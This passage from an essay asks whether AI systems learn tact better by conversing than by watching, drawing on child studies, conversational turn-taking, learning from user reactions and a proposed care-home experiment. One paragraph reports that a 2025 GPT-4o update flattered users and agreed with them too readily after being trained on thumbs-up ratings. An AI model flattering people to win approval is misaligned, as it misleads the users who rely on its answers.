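In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested whether toddlers learning new verbs need a teacher in the same room or only one who responds to them. Of 36 children aged 24 to 30 months, some met the teacher in person, some talked to her by video chat, and the rest watched a recording of her chatting with another child. Only the first two groups learned the verbs. Like the carried kittens, the third group saw much the same thing as the others but could not affect it.

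The children learned from the teacher on the screen even though she couldn't touch anything in their room. Unlike a network, the children had bodies and may have paid less attention to someone who didn't respond to them. But the experiment suggests that a conversation can teach things that a recording of one doesn't, even without physical contact.

Software can hold conversations, and Ma and Narayanan count dialogue with people among the interactions that can teach it about causes. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. This obstacle is smaller for social learning, because the people who answer a talking device are already there.

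Pezzulo and colleagues make a stronger case for the body, but they point out that many of the skills behind conversation, such as taking turns and recognising intentions, come before language. They suggest training future systems partly through social interaction, which fits De Jaegher and Di Paolo's idea of participatory sense-making.

### Listening while speaking

Turn-taking is a good place to look for evidence, because an onlooker never has to do it. Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages for *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). The gap averaged about a fifth of a second, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. Since people need longer than a fifth of a second to prepare even one word, they must start planning a reply before the other person has finished.

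A simple voice assistant waits for a fixed period of silence before replying. With a 0.7-second wait, it will be slow with everyone and still interrupt a grieving woman who pauses for two seconds mid-sentence. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams, so it can keep listening while it talks, stop when someone interrupts, or say "mm-hm" without taking over.

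A system that can do these things may still do them at the wrong moment. In *Talking Turns*, Siddhant Arora and colleagues (2025) tested voice systems of that period against patterns learned from conversations between people. The systems sometimes failed to speak up when they should have, interrupted too aggressively and rarely gave signals like "mm-hm". Newer systems may be better. Judging when a silence needs an answer is harder than avoiding overlaps. Timing was also the models' weakest point in PsycheMME.

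### Learning from people's reactions

The best evidence that software can learn by being answered comes from a game in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024). Zizhao Chen and colleagues had people describe abstract shapes for a model to pick out from a larger set. When the model chose wrongly, people tended to rephrase the description or sound annoyed. The researchers had the model judge from such replies which of its past choices had worked, then trained it on the results. Over thousands of exchanges, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82%, without anyone labelling its answers.

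Although the model had no body, people's ordinary reactions were enough to correct it. But the players wanted it to find the right shapes, so they had good reason to show when it was wrong. Tact is harder to learn from reactions, because people often hide their displeasure to be polite. A resident who tells a care worker "I'm fine" may well say "thank you" to a device that has just said something clumsy.

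An AI that learns from people's reactions can also learn the wrong lesson. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

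Later behaviour might be a better guide than an immediate reaction. If the resident starts a conversation with the device the next day, that is stronger evidence than her "thank you". To use this evidence, the software has to record what it said to her and link it to what she did a day later. It also needs to keep corrections. When a staff member tells it to leave her alone on days like this, it could save the advice as a note and read it before the next conversation, without changing its weights.

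The game and Moshi show that software without a body can take part in an exchange and learn from how people respond, but neither shows that taking part makes software more tactful.

### A watcher, a talker and a robot

Comparing one company's chatbot with another company's robot wouldn't reveal what acting adds, because the two would differ in too many other ways. A fair comparison would start with copies of one model, train them for the same number of hours with the same kinds of sensor, and vary only what each copy can do. With the agreement of residents and staff, it could use these four:

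| Copy | What it learns from | What it can do while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Talker | Its own conversations | Speak, ask, stay silent and take correction |
| Watcher A | The talker's recordings | Nothing |
| Robot | Its own visits to residents | Everything the talker can, and also move about and hand things over |
| Watcher B | The robot's recordings | Nothing |

Each watcher is in the position of a carried kitten. It would be given the full record, including what the talker or the robot did and how people responded, because V-JEPA 2 learned the effects of actions from that kind of record. If the talker did better than watcher A, the advantage would come from choosing what to say and seeing what followed.

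Watcher B is needed because a robot can go round the bed and see the resident's face. If watcher B did as well as the robot, the better view would explain the robot's success, and the care home could simply move the camera.

The copies would then face the same new situations in a care home where none of them had learned. At first they would only watch recordings and choose whether to speak, wait or fetch someone. Some recordings should come in pairs that, like the pictures in *The Flip Test*, differ in one decisive detail, such as the tone of "I'm fine". Afterwards, every copy would be allowed to talk to residents. Without the first stage, the talker might do better only because it could ask when unsure, which is useful but doesn't show that it had learned more.

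Where they can, residents should say which response they would have wanted, because onlookers may misread them. The talker and the robot should also vary their behaviour at random during training, but only between options that staff consider equally acceptable, such as speaking now or in ten minutes. Otherwise their recordings would have the same flaw as the recordings of the care worker's 100 mornings.

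Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose one copy makes the right choice 67% of the time and another 79%, which is roughly the gap between the best model and people on timing in PsycheMME. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need a little over 200 independent decisions from each copy. Decisions about the same resident are not independent, so the researchers would need many residents as well as many mornings.
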